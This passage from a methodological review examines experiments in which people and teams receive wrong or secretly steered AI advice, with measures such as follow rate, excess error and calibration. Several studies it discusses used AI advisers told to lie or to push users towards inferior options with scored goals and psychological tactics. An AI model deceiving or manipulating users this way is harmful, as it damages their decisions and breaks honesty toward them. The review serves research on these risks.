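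The cause of the loss is less clear. Qin and colleagues attribute it to the presence of an AI teammate, but the two kinds of team differed in several other ways. They took part in separate phases of the study. Alice was played by a practised experimenter, while the third member of the all-human teams was a beginner who could learn the task alongside her teammates. Alice also used a monitor and keyboard instead of a headset. A cleaner test would be to have the same hidden expert fly with every team, in the same phase and with the same equipment, and to introduce her as an AI to half of them and as a person to the rest. Any difference would then have to come from what the teams believed about her.

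Two more groups help isolate the effect of wrong answers. One has an AI that is always correct. The other has an irrelevant AI, which speaks just as often and in the same voice but says nothing that bears on the answer.

| Comparison | What the difference includes |
|---|---|
| Wrong AI and no AI | Harm from the wrong answers, plus the effect of having an AI at all |
| Wrong AI and correct AI | Harm from the wrong answers, plus the loss of help from correct ones |
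| Wrong AI and irrelevant AI | Harm from the wrong answers, if both AIs are equally distracting and credible |
| Irrelevant AI and no AI | The effect of having an AI at all |

Baker and colleagues compared wrong cues with correct ones. In dim light, an eight-person majority was right on 99.0% of trials with a correct cue and 42.7% with a wrong one. The 56-point gap includes both the harm from wrong cues and, presumably, the benefit from correct ones. For example, if the majority would have been right on 90% of trials with no cue, the wrong cues lowered accuracy by 47 points and the correct ones raised it by 9.

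The irrelevant AI is the hardest control to design, since a team may decide that an assistant with nothing useful to say is broken and stop listening to it. It also has to be a separate condition from the misleading AI. In the experiment by Riedl and colleagues, the "unhelpful" condition mixed misleading hints with hints that merely repeated the instructions, and every team had an AI. The experiment can therefore compare helpful and unhelpful hints, but it can't show whether the unhelpful ones misled people or just wasted their time.

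### Measuring the damage

As a formula, the follow rate is

$$F = \frac{\text{wrong AI answers adopted}}{\text{wrong-cue trials}}$$

A related measure, the *switch rate*, is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person then accepted the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses it to test whether people switch more often when they reported higher trust after the previous problem.

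Neither rate includes a comparison with what people would do without a cue. *Excess error* does:

$$E = \text{error rate with the wrong cue} - \text{error rate on the same questions with no cue}$$

Suppose thirty teams each answer ten four-option questions with a wrong cue, and thirty other teams answer the same questions with no AI. Each group makes 300 team decisions.

| | Wrong cue | No AI |
|---|---|---|
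| Gave the wrong answer that the AI recommends | 150 (50%) | 36 (12%) |
| Gave some other wrong answer | 15 (5%) | 54 (18%) |
| Gave the right answer | 135 (45%) | 210 (70%) |

The follow rate is 50%, but 12% of teams would have given that answer anyway, so the cue moved 38% of decisions to the AI's answer. The excess error is smaller, at 25 points (55% − 30%). The other 13 points come from decisions that would have been wrong in some other way, so the AI changed those answers without making the team less accurate. If a third group with an irrelevant AI were wrong 36% of the time, 6 of the 25 points would come from having an AI present and 19 from its wrong answers.

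The baseline matters even more when the adversary is adaptive. In Musaffar and colleagues' experiment, the assistant lied by repeating the answer of the player who had been most accurate so far, in rounds where that player was wrong. The team was already likely to fail in those rounds, so a raw follow rate would exaggerate the assistant's influence.

To tell good judgement from blanket distrust, researchers use *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how inclined they are to say yes. Let $H$ be the share of the AI's correct answers that a person accepts, and let $F$ be her follow rate. If $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, her *sensitivity* and *response bias* are

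$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Suppose Ann accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, while Ben accepts 50% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Both have a $d'$ of 1.28, so they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong. They differ only in bias, which is −0.64 for Ann and +0.64 for Ben. Ben looks much harder to fool because his follow rate on wrong answers is a fifth of Ann's, but this is because he is more reluctant to accept any answer. If there are two options and the AI is right 90% of the time, Ann ends up right on 86% of trials and Ben on 54%.

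Fabio and colleagues needed this distinction because their participants accepted more answers labelled "ChatGPT" than answers labelled "Computer". On the puzzles with tempting wrong answers, however, the label made no significant difference to sensitivity or bias. Estimating sensitivity and bias requires a reasonable number of trials per person. With three wrong cues each, many people will accept all of them or none, which makes $z(F)$ infinite. Researchers can apply a correction or estimate everyone's scores together in one model, but neither adds information about the individual.

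Confidence needs its own measure, because a team that weights votes by confidence depends on it. People are *well calibrated* if they are right on about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. To measure this, a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{mean confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\,\bigr|$$

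where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. She should do this for correct and wrong cues separately. Suppose people are 90% confident and 95% accurate when the AI is right, but 80% confident and 40% accurate when it is wrong. If one cue in ten is wrong, their average confidence over all trials is 89% and their accuracy is 89.5%. The average looks almost perfect, yet on wrong-cue trials they are overconfident by 40 points.

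To measure overconfidence, researchers need confidence ratings they can compare directly with accuracy. The drone operators rated their confidence from 0 ("not confident") to 100 ("very confident"), so a rating of 80 didn't mean they expected to be right 80% of the time. Such ratings can show whether people are more confident when they are right, but not whether they are overconfident. For a two-option task, researchers can avoid this problem by asking participants to estimate their chance of being right, from 50% (guessing) to 100%.

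### Why the team is the unit of analysis

People in the same team hear the same AI and influence one another, so their answers tend to be alike. Counting them as separate observations makes the results look more certain than they are. The size of the problem depends on the *intra-team correlation* $\rho$, which is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between teams. With $n$ people in teams of average size $m$, the effective sample size is roughly

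$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Riedl and colleagues had 69 people in 20 teams, an average of 3.45 per team. If the intra-team correlation were 0.3, the effective sample would be 69 / (1 + 2.45 × 0.3), or about 40 people. If teammates always answered alike, the effective sample would be 20. Adding new teams would increase it more than adding people to existing teams, because each extra member's answers largely repeat those of their teammates.

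When the outcome is a team decision, the unit of analysis has to be the team, since each team produces only one answer per trial. Qin and colleagues analysed their 22 teams this way, which is why their $F$ statistic has 20 degrees of freedom rather than the 50 or so it would have if they had counted people. Riedl and colleagues accounted for teams in their main analysis of language, but their reported test of whether members shared an understanding of the task has the degrees of freedom expected for 69 separate people.

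Calculated teams can make a study's sample look larger than it is. Baker and colleagues formed 24,310 different eight-person teams from 17 participants. Because the teams share members, the evidence still comes from only 17 people.

### Did anyone notice?

A team that resists a wrong cue may have judged well, or its members may have missed the cue or guessed what the experiment was about. Researchers have to check for the last two. The simplest way to check whether people noticed the cue is to ask them, soon after a few of the trials, what the AI recommended. Records of what people did are better evidence than their later opinions of the AI. If the software logs when someone opens a map or looks up a source, researchers can tell whether that person tried to verify the answer, which they can't tell from a correct final answer.

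Researchers should also check that participants perceived the AI as intended. Riedl and colleagues used both a professional actor's voice and a synthetic one, and had an outside panel confirm that the synthetic voice didn't sound human. In a Wizard of Oz study, the equivalent check is to ask participants at the end whether they thought they were dealing with a machine.

When checking for suspicion, researchers should ask an open question such as "Did anything about the AI seem odd?" before any direct one, because asking "Did you think the AI was misleading you?" suggests the idea to participants. Both questions must come before the debriefing. The direct question is still worth asking because participants can notice errors without suspecting deliberate deception, and only that suspicion threatens the experiment. In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants could tell quite well how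 often the assistant had been wrong. But when asked why, those with the always-wrong assistant rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7.

Dropping suspicious participants can bias the result. People are more likely to become suspicious when the AI is wrong, so dropping them removes the most alert people from the misleading condition and leaves the control groups intact, which makes the cue look more powerful than it was. It is safer to report the results for everyone first, then show whether they change when the suspicious participants are excluded.

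### A specification

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether discussion protects three-person teams from a wrong AI. She could write forty questions with known answers, then pretest the questions and the planted wrong answers on people with no AI. She would randomly assign whole teams to one of four conditions: no AI, an always-correct AI, an irrelevant AI, or an AI that is wrong on four of the forty questions. Those four questions would vary from team to team so that the errors don't always fall on the hardest ones. The first error would come at a random point after the tenth question.

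Each member would answer privately and estimate their chance of being right, then see the AI's answer and answer privately again. The team would then discuss the question and decide. The second private answers show what a vote without discussion would have produced, so the researcher can separate the effect of the discussion from that of the cue. She would tell everyone, truthfully, that the AI can be wrong. She would withhold the correct answers until the end, unless she wanted to study how teams learn to distrust the AI. Before collecting any data, she would choose excess error per team as the main outcome and publish the plan.

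Getting enough teams is the hard part. If follow rates vary as much between teams as they did between individuals above, she needs about 37 teams in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two conditions at the usual 5% significance level. Across four conditions, that is 148 teams, or 444 people. Riedl and colleagues had five teams in each of their four conditions.

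## One person with a wrong or secretly steered AI adviser

Testing people one at a time is much cheaper than assembling 148 teams, and it measures how often individuals follow wrong or steered advice that a team would have to correct. The published rates range from under 20% to over 80%, but much of that range exists because researchers counted different things. A very high rate can also result in only fairly modest damage.

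### Wrong answers to puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles of the bat-and-ball kind, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the first of their three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot on the same page. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. People could consult or ignore it before typing their own answer.

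When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. But they consulted it on only 52.8% of the trials where it was set up to be wrong, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of those trials. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with a chatbot solved 31.5% when it was wrong, a difference of 14 percentage points. The 79.8% follow rate is much higher than this difference partly because it includes people who would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway.

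Wrong advice made people lose a net 31% of the answers they would have got right alone, while correct advice corrected 46% of the answers they would have got wrong. People were therefore somewhat selective, which helps a team because a majority vote works much better when members copy right answers more readily than wrong ones.

Access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who faced more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked participants to rate their confidence after every puzzle, and the ratings were about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. A rating ten points higher still went with 22% greater odds of being right, but that is a weak signal for a team that wants to weight its votes by confidence.

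The third experiment also tested whether money and feedback would protect people. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce what they call "cognitive surrender", the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer.

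But the same people also got much better at the puzzles without any AI. Everyone had to solve one randomly placed puzzle alone, and this gives a baseline for each group:

| | Right when alone | Right when the chatbot was wrong | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Money and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

The difference between 11.7 and 18.7 is within sampling error, but there is no sign that wrong advice harmed the paid participants less. It made both groups lose a little under 30% of the answers they would have got right alone. The paid participants probably rejected more of the chatbot's errors in part because they knew more of the right answers. The follow rate alone would therefore overstate the safeguard's effect.

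### Wrong answers to questions about films

When people can decline to answer, a different kind of loss appears. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions so that a language model would answer wrongly, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, did so almost every time. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, some participants worked alone and others had access to the model's answers. After the first experiment, the researchers replaced live answers with one of three wrong answers saved for each question.

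With no money at stake, people working alone were right 27.5% of the time and people with the AI 9.2% of the time. With the AI, the share of "don't know" and similar responses fell from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in a replication. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

Marcoccia and colleagues report accuracy, not follow rates. If the AI was always wrong, the drop in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% means that people gave up about two thirds of the answers they would have got right. In the last three experiments, they gave up around 95% of their "don't know" responses. People who remembered something about the film therefore seem to have resisted the AI more often than people who had no idea.

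A team member who says "I don't know" leaves the decision to those who may know better. In the fourth experiment, again without money, of every 100 responses from people working alone, 28 were right, 32 were "don't know" and 40 were wrong. With the AI, 11 were right, two were "don't know" and 87 were wrong. If people working without the AI voted as a team, the right answer might still win the most votes, because about a third of the members would abstain and the wrong votes might be split among different answers. If they each used the AI, almost everyone would vote and almost everyone would be wrong.

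Paying for accuracy helped a little. In the last three experiments, some people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the first of the three, the payments raised accuracy with the AI from 10% to 17% and reduced the number of questions on which people asked for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six. They would still have done better to decline every question, because at their accuracy, people with the AI lost an average of 6.4 cents per question under the payment rule, compared with 1.3 cents for people working alone.

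The last experiment showed people the AI's answer automatically, as a search engine does with its summary. Without money at stake, they were right 7% of the time and said "don't know" 1% of the time. These figures are close to the 11% and 2% in the previous experiment, where people saw the AI's answer only if they asked. The similarity is unsurprising, since they had asked on 88% of the questions.

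These figures are weak evidence of how often people go wrong with AI in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5. All of them failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Unlike the puzzles, the questions left people with only their memory to check the answer against, so their errors may not count as automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition.

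### When the advice is steered

Advice is *wrong* if it conflicts with the facts or recommends a clearly worse option. It is *steered* if someone has decided in advance which option it should favour. Advice can be wrong without being steered, as when a language model invents the colour of a uniform. It can also be steered without being wrong. A bank's chatbot that promotes the bank's own fund gives steered advice even if that fund is the best one.

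Steered advice needs its own measure because there may be no error to count. The researcher can assign the favoured option at random and compare how often people choose option A in the two cases:

$$S = P(A \mid \text{AI favours } A) - P(A \mid \text{AI favours } B)$$

If people ignore the AI, $S$ is zero. If they copy it with a fixed probability and otherwise choose for themselves, $S$ equals that probability, regardless of what they would have chosen alone.

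Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) studied decisions in which both options were defensible. They randomly assigned the AI's lean, and 50 practitioners went with it 86% of the time. Practitioners who ignored the AI would have agreed with a random lean about half the time. If the AI leaned each way equally often, $S$ is 2 × 0.86 − 1, or 0.72, so its lean determined about seven decisions in ten. Because either choice was defensible, a second checker who reviewed the decisions one by one might approve them all, and the bias would show up only when someone compared many decisions.

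An adviser can also steer people towards a plainly worse option. In an online experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people a choice between two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30.

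Bad advice can change more people's choices than good advice even if both are equally persuasive. Suppose 60% of people would choose the better fund unaided, and everyone follows the chatbot half the time whatever it recommends. Good advice can then change the choices of only the other 40%, for a gain of 20 points, while bad advice can change the choices of the 60%, for a loss of 30 points.

The chatbot was just as influential when Greubel and colleagues presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest, so disclosure was not an effective safeguard in this experiment. Human advisers the researchers paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less than the chatbot.

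The 233 participants in Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, received no such disclosure. Each considered three hypothetical decisions, either about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Every decision had one best option and three inferior ones. For purchases, the inferior options were a product that didn't exist, one that was more than the person needed and one that created dependence, such as through a subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser and rated them again.

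One group had a neutral adviser, a second had an adviser with a hidden aim, and a third had an adviser with the same kind of aim plus a list of psychological tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post about the version of the study that *PNAS* published in September 2026, describes the hidden aim as a scoring rule in the adviser's instructions. The adviser earned 100 points if the user ended up with the target option, 50 for another inferior option and nothing for the best one. The advisers also had the participants' personality profiles, and each conversation lasted at least ten turns.

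In the financial decisions, participants switched to an inferior option 61.4% of the time with the adviser that had a hidden aim and 28.3% of the time with the neutral adviser. In the emotional decisions, they did so 42.3% and 12.8% of the time. The preprint's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral adviser in the financial decisions, but the reported effect size fits 28.3%. With either figure, many participants chose a worse option after talking to an adviser that was meant to help, so the hidden aim accounts for only roughly half of the 61.4%. According to Nonalgorithmic, the *PNAS* version reports shifts of up to 38 points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones.

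Adding the tactics didn't lead to more harmful switches, but it did shift people's ratings further in the financial decisions. The tactics also seem to have made the adviser's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of one unprompted when the adviser had the tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden aim and none when it was neutral. Even so, 78.9% and 86.8% of the people with the two steered advisers called them helpful, so a team that judged its AI by how helpful it seemed would have kept using either one.

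The decisions were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money. But experiments with fixed scripts may understate the risk, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI was more persuasive than expert humans.

### One person among several AIs

A person who resists bad advice can still be outvoted. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put one person on a bridge-design team with two AI teammates, and each of the three had an equal vote on every change to the structure. According to Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You*, 175 engineering students each worked through 30 trials with AIs named Alex and Taylor. The researchers varied how well the AIs performed and whether they agreed with the student or outvoted them.

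A single AI that was frequently wrong significantly worsened the team's performance. As a simplified example with two options, suppose the student is right 70% of the time, each of the two AIs is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 86% of the time. If one AI's accuracy falls to 40%, the majority's falls to 71%, barely better than the student alone. The unreliable AI can do this harm even if the others ignore its advice, because its vote still counts.

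The students didn't react very negatively to being outvoted when the result was better than their own idea. But changes in their self-confidence didn't consistently match whether the team's choice was better or worse than theirs. Psychology Today adds that self-confidence rose when poorly performing AIs outvoted them. This may be reasonable, since a student who sees a bad design beat a good one has some reason to trust herself more. However, she can't act on that confidence if both AIs vote against her again.

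Several AIs can also sway a person without having a vote. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026), people discussed a question with several AI agents and reported their opinion and confidence five times along the way. On informative tasks, agents that formed a united majority changed people's opinions fastest and most. A persistent minority had less influence at first but sometimes produced slower, deeper changes. In a third condition, dissent gradually spread among the agents, and the spread itself seemed to persuade people.

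People evidently treat agreement among AIs as evidence, but it is weaker evidence than it looks if the agents share errors or follow the same hidden instruction. The same experiment suggests that having one agent disagree on purpose might be a safeguard, but its value would depend on whether that agent was right more often than the majority it opposed.

### What explains the spread

The results look more alike when each has a comparison beside it.

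| Study | What people did | Comparison | With wrong or steered advice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Solved a puzzle | 45.8% alone | 31.5% | −14 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, no money at stake | Got a film detail right | 27.5% alone | 9.2% | −18 |
| *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* | Chose a plan from the AI's poor suggestions | 1.8% alone | 17.8% | +16 |
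| Sabour and colleagues, financial decisions | Switched to an inferior option | 28.3% with a neutral adviser | 61.4% | +33 |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | Chose the option the AI favoured | 50% by chance | 86% | +36 |

The advice had a larger effect in the two studies of steering, but this may be partly an artefact. In the film study, accuracy could fall by at most 27.5 points, because people were right only 27.5% of the time to begin with. Relative to starting accuracy, the drop was 67% for the films and 31% for the puzzles.

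Much of the remaining gap between films and puzzles seems to come from how often people consulted the AI. When they had the choice and no money was at stake, they consulted it on about nine in ten film questions but only half of the puzzles. If those who consulted it were otherwise similar to those who didn't, doing so reduced their correct answers by about 70% on films and 59% on puzzles. People are therefore both more likely to consult the AI on harder questions and less able to challenge its answer.

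Difficulty may also explain why paying for accuracy had different effects in the film and puzzle experiments. In the last two film experiments, payment made no difference to people working alone, but it reduced the harm from the AI from 17 to 11 points and from 20 to 13. Trying harder couldn't help people remember a detail such as the colour of a turtle, so payment could only make them less willing to defer to the AI. With the puzzles, trying harder produced more right answers, so there were more for wrong advice to displace.

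Shaw and Nave always paired money with feedback, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two, though the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback matters on its own. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6% when they worked alone, but people who consulted a wrong chatbot followed it about as often as they did without a time limit (72.3% compared with 74.6%).

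Expertise offers limited protection. The sepsis clinicians rarely chose the poor plans on their own, but did so about ten times as often after the AI listed them as options to consider. The practitioners in the study by Herdagdelen and colleagues followed the AI very often, but both options were defensible, so their knowledge gave them little reason to refuse. General reasoning ability doesn't consistently predict who resists wrong advice either. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, but the second experiment found no such relationship. In both experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice.

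People don't always defer to the AI, and in an older game experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory, they mostly ignored it. Players who think they understand a game may see little reason to ask for help, whereas very few people consider themselves experts on details such as the hairstyles in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. A researcher can therefore get a high or low follow rate by choosing the task, and the rate on one task doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

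### Why a team could do better or worse

None of these experiments shows what a team of humans would do, even on the same task. Predicting a team's vote requires knowing which people are wrong on the same trials, and these designs mostly don't provide that. Members of a real team would often face the same error, but Shaw and Nave drew the chatbot's right and wrong answers separately for each person, so two people working on the same puzzle could receive opposite advice. Marcoccia and colleagues showed different people different wrong answers, and each participant in the study by Sabour and colleagues had a separate conversation.

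Individuals also differed from these averages in ways that could matter a great deal in a team. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy didn't depend significantly on whether the chatbot was right. If such people joined teams at random, about 73% of three-person teams would include at least one of them. That person could object when the other two had copied the chatbot's mistake.

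But her objection would often be wrong as well. In the control group of the third experiment, people who rarely used the chatbot solved 41.9% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, compared with 26.8% for regular users. She might also never form a separate view, because one teammate could open the chat and read the answer aloud. The rest of the team might take it as that teammate's suggestion and not think to ask where it came from.

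## Teams calculated from people tested separately

The drone task gave everyone the same cues, unlike the puzzle and film experiments, so Baker and colleagues could pick any eight operators and count their recorded answers to a trial as votes.

### Voting against a wrong frame

Baker and colleagues recruited 20 people and analysed 17, excluding the others because of poor recordings or trials that didn't line up with everyone else's. Each operator completed six eight-minute blocks of 50 trials (20 targets and 30 non-targets). Three blocks had midday light. The other three had half as much light and a low sun, which the researchers call high workload. But the dim light made it harder for operators to see without giving them more to do, so they had good reason to rely on an AI that was right about five times in six.

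On the estimated 25 wrong-cue trials in dim light, eight-person teams and their members performed as follows:

| Who or what decides | Right on wrong-cue trials |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% |
| Average individual | 43.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 54.4% |
| Vote weighted by brain activity | 68.3% |
| Best individual | 82.6% |

The majority vote was no more accurate than the average member. If eight people are each right 43.5% of the time, make independent errors and settle ties by coin toss, their majority is right only 36% of the time. Differences in skill between the operators would hardly change that figure. The actual vote did better than that, which suggests that the operators' errors clustered, with some wrong frames fooling nearly everyone and others fooling few people. As in the earlier model of clustered copying, a vote then makes little difference to accuracy on wrong-cue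 trials.

The figure for the best individual uses whichever member of each team turned out to be most accurate, which nobody could have known beforehand. Luck also inflates this figure. Even if all the operators had been equally good, the best of eight over 25 trials would have averaged about 58%. The actual figure is much higher, so some operators really were better at resisting wrong frames. To find out whether a team could use this difference, a researcher could pick the best operator on half of the trials and score that operator on the other half. The trials should include some with correct frames, because an operator who distrusted every frame would score well on the wrong ones.

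### Why confidence helped

Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy by about 12 points, a surprisingly large gain given earlier research on calculated teams. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) paired people who had worked alone and took the more confident person's answer. When 38 people looked for the odd one out in two displays, this rule was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair.

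But taking the more confident answer backfired on questions that most people got wrong. When people compared the lengths of irregular lines that tended to fool them, the better member was right 25.0% of the time and the more confident answer only 17.1%. Taking the less confident answer would have been right 34.2% of the time. Koriat argues that people draw on the same pool of impressions, so their confidence reflects how popular an answer is, whether or not it is true. Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to be surer than someone who says Canberra.

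On the drone task's wrong-cue trials, most answers were also wrong, yet weighting votes by confidence helped. Operators who saw the object clearly may have been both more accurate and more confident, while those who followed the frame were unsure. Or better operators may have given higher ratings throughout. Koriat removed differences in how high people's ratings generally were by rescaling each person's ratings to the same average and spread. Baker and colleagues scaled everyone's ratings together, so an operator who always gave high ratings counted for more in the vote. Rescaling the drone ratings person by person would show which explanation is right.

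Part of the gain may also come from breaking ties. If errors were independent, about a quarter of eight-person votes on wrong-cue trials would end four to four. The majority rule settles these ties with a coin toss, whereas confidence can tip them towards the better-informed side. Teams with an odd number of members would avoid ties.

The drone operators saw only a colour from the AI, and their confidence might be less useful if the AI also stated its own. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, by Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested 20 people in a game about allocating resources during a pandemic. Each person had an AI teammate, and the team adopted the choice of whichever member was more confident. Two versions of the AI made the same choices, but one reported confidence ten points higher. People who played with that version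 gradually became more confident without performing any better. The results are preliminary and the AI wasn't deliberately misleading. Still, an AI that gave a wrong verdict with high confidence might raise the confidence ratings of people who followed it, which would give the wrong votes more weight.

### Turning brain activity into votes

The most unusual safeguard in the drone study uses EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It developed from work at the University of Essex. In *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*, Poli, Valeriani and Cinel (2014) tested ten people on a visual matching task. Weighting their votes by brain activity, or by brain activity and response time together, almost always did better than a simple majority vote in a group of the same size.

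The review *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes three ways to combine several people's EEG. A researcher can average the raw signals, put everyone's measurements into one large classifier, or train a separate classifier for each person and combine their outputs by vote. Several studies in the review favour the last method, which Baker and colleagues also chose.

For each trial, the researchers took one second of the recording, from 0.2 seconds before the frame appeared to 0.8 seconds after. At each of the 32 electrodes, they measured the average and maximum voltage, the variance, and the strength of three brain rhythms. From these 192 measurements, a program selected the five most informative for each operator. It then trained a classifier to find the boundary that best separated the trials the operator got right from those the operator got wrong. The further a trial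 lay from the boundary, the higher the classifier's confidence and the more weight its vote received.

Baker and colleagues describe their method as "neuro-decoupled", meaning that it doesn't use the operator's behaviour. They list only the classifier's prediction and its confidence as inputs. The classifier predicts whether an operator will be right or wrong, and it is unclear how that prediction becomes a vote for target or non-target. If an operator presses non-target while her brain activity resembles that of her past mistakes, the obvious approach is to count her as a vote for target, but that requires knowing which button she pressed.

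### Does the eye see what the operator misses?

Baker and colleagues attribute the method's success to what they call the "Truth Signal". They propose that the visual areas at the back of the brain still register what the object is, even when a wrong frame leads the operator to press the wrong button. The frontal areas that would normally detect the conflict miss it, but the classifier can use the visual signal directly.

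The researchers have also given a nearly opposite account of the same experiment. In that account, the most useful electrode in dim light was F9, low on the left side of the forehead, and its signal reflected the frontal effort of overcoming the AI's cue. They also reported there that the EEG team was 98% accurate and beat the best individual. In the abstract of their December 2025 revision, they give the team's accuracy as 68.3% and concede that it did not beat the best individual. An electrode so close to the eye also picks up eye movements, although the researchers tried to remove these from the recordings.

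The testing procedure may explain the higher figure. The methods section describes applying each operator's finished classifier to all her valid trials, which would include the trials used to train it. A classifier tested on its own training data can appear much more accurate than it is. If the 68.3% came from the same procedure, it is probably too high as well.

The apparent truth signal could also be a response to the colour of the frame. On wrong-cue trials, every target had a blue frame and every non-target had a red one, so a classifier that detected only the colour could identify every object by reversing the AI's verdict. Visual areas would register the colour even when the operator pressed the wrong button, so this signal would also seem to survive a wrong decision. Trials with correct frames offer a test because their colours are swapped. A signal that represents the object should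 stay the same on both kinds of trial, while one that represents the colour should reverse.

The EEG vote was 14 points less accurate than the best individual. Even if EEG does provide a real truth signal, a team that could identify the member who best resists wrong frames, for example by testing everyone in advance, might do better to give that person more weight than to record everyone's EEG.

### Millions of decisions from 17 people

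Baker and colleagues calculated the decisions of every possible team of two, four, six and eight operators. Seventeen people can form

$$136 + 2{,}380 + 12{,}376 + 24{,}310 = 39{,}202$$

such teams, and about 300 trials for each gives the 11.7 million decisions that the researchers report. Going through every combination is a sensible way to calculate an average, since the result doesn't depend on which teams happened to form.

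But the teams overlap heavily. Each operator belongs to nearly half of the eight-person teams, and two of these teams chosen at random share almost four members on average. At most two eight-person teams can be formed without sharing a member. The researchers nevertheless compared voting rules with paired statistical tests that treat each team as a separate observation. With so many teams, even small differences produce very large test statistics, which don't measure how likely the result is to hold for other operators. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues object to testing simulated results this way, because anyone who can generate more simulated data can make almost any difference significant.

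The 17 operators averaged 43.5% accuracy on wrong-cue trials, with a rough 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 58%. This interval assumes that their accuracies followed a bell curve, in which case the gap between the average and best individuals implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. So although these 17 people did worse than chance on average, it is uncertain whether operators in general would.

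The difference between two voting rules could be more certain, because both rules use the same people. To measure how certain it is, the researchers could draw 17 operators at random from the original 17, allowing repeats, then recalculate the teams and the difference between the rules. Repeating this thousands of times, a method called the *bootstrap*, would show how much the result depends on who took part. They should also resample the trials, because the EEG vote's 25.7-point advantage over the majority amounts to only about six of the 25 wrong-cue trials, and a few unusual objects could account for much of it. The data aren't public, but other researchers can request them under an agreement with the British defence laboratory that funded the work.

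### Fast and slow cues

In the first study, the AI's verdict always appeared with the object. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) varied this timing. All the trials took place in dim light. In three blocks, the frame showed its colour immediately and the AI was right 78% of the time. In the other three, the colour appeared after 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and the AI was right 90% of the time. Each condition had 150 trials, so about 33 of the fast cues and 15 of the slow ones were wrong.

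When the cue was wrong, individuals were right 50.2% of the time with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one. The eight-person teams were right 74.1% of the time with the fast AI and 100.0% with the slow one. The researchers conclude that the fast AI led people to comply instantly and blindly. They argue that the slow one caused hesitation and conflict, from which teams could recover because their members' errors cancelled out.

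Simple voting doesn't produce such large recoveries. The table compares the reported teams with eight people who have the same average accuracy, make independent errors and have equal votes.

| Condition | Average individual | Independent, equal votes | Reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, dim light | 43.5% | 36% | 42.6% |
| Fast cue | 50.2% | 50% | 74.1% |
| Slow cue | 61.1% | 73% | 100.0% |

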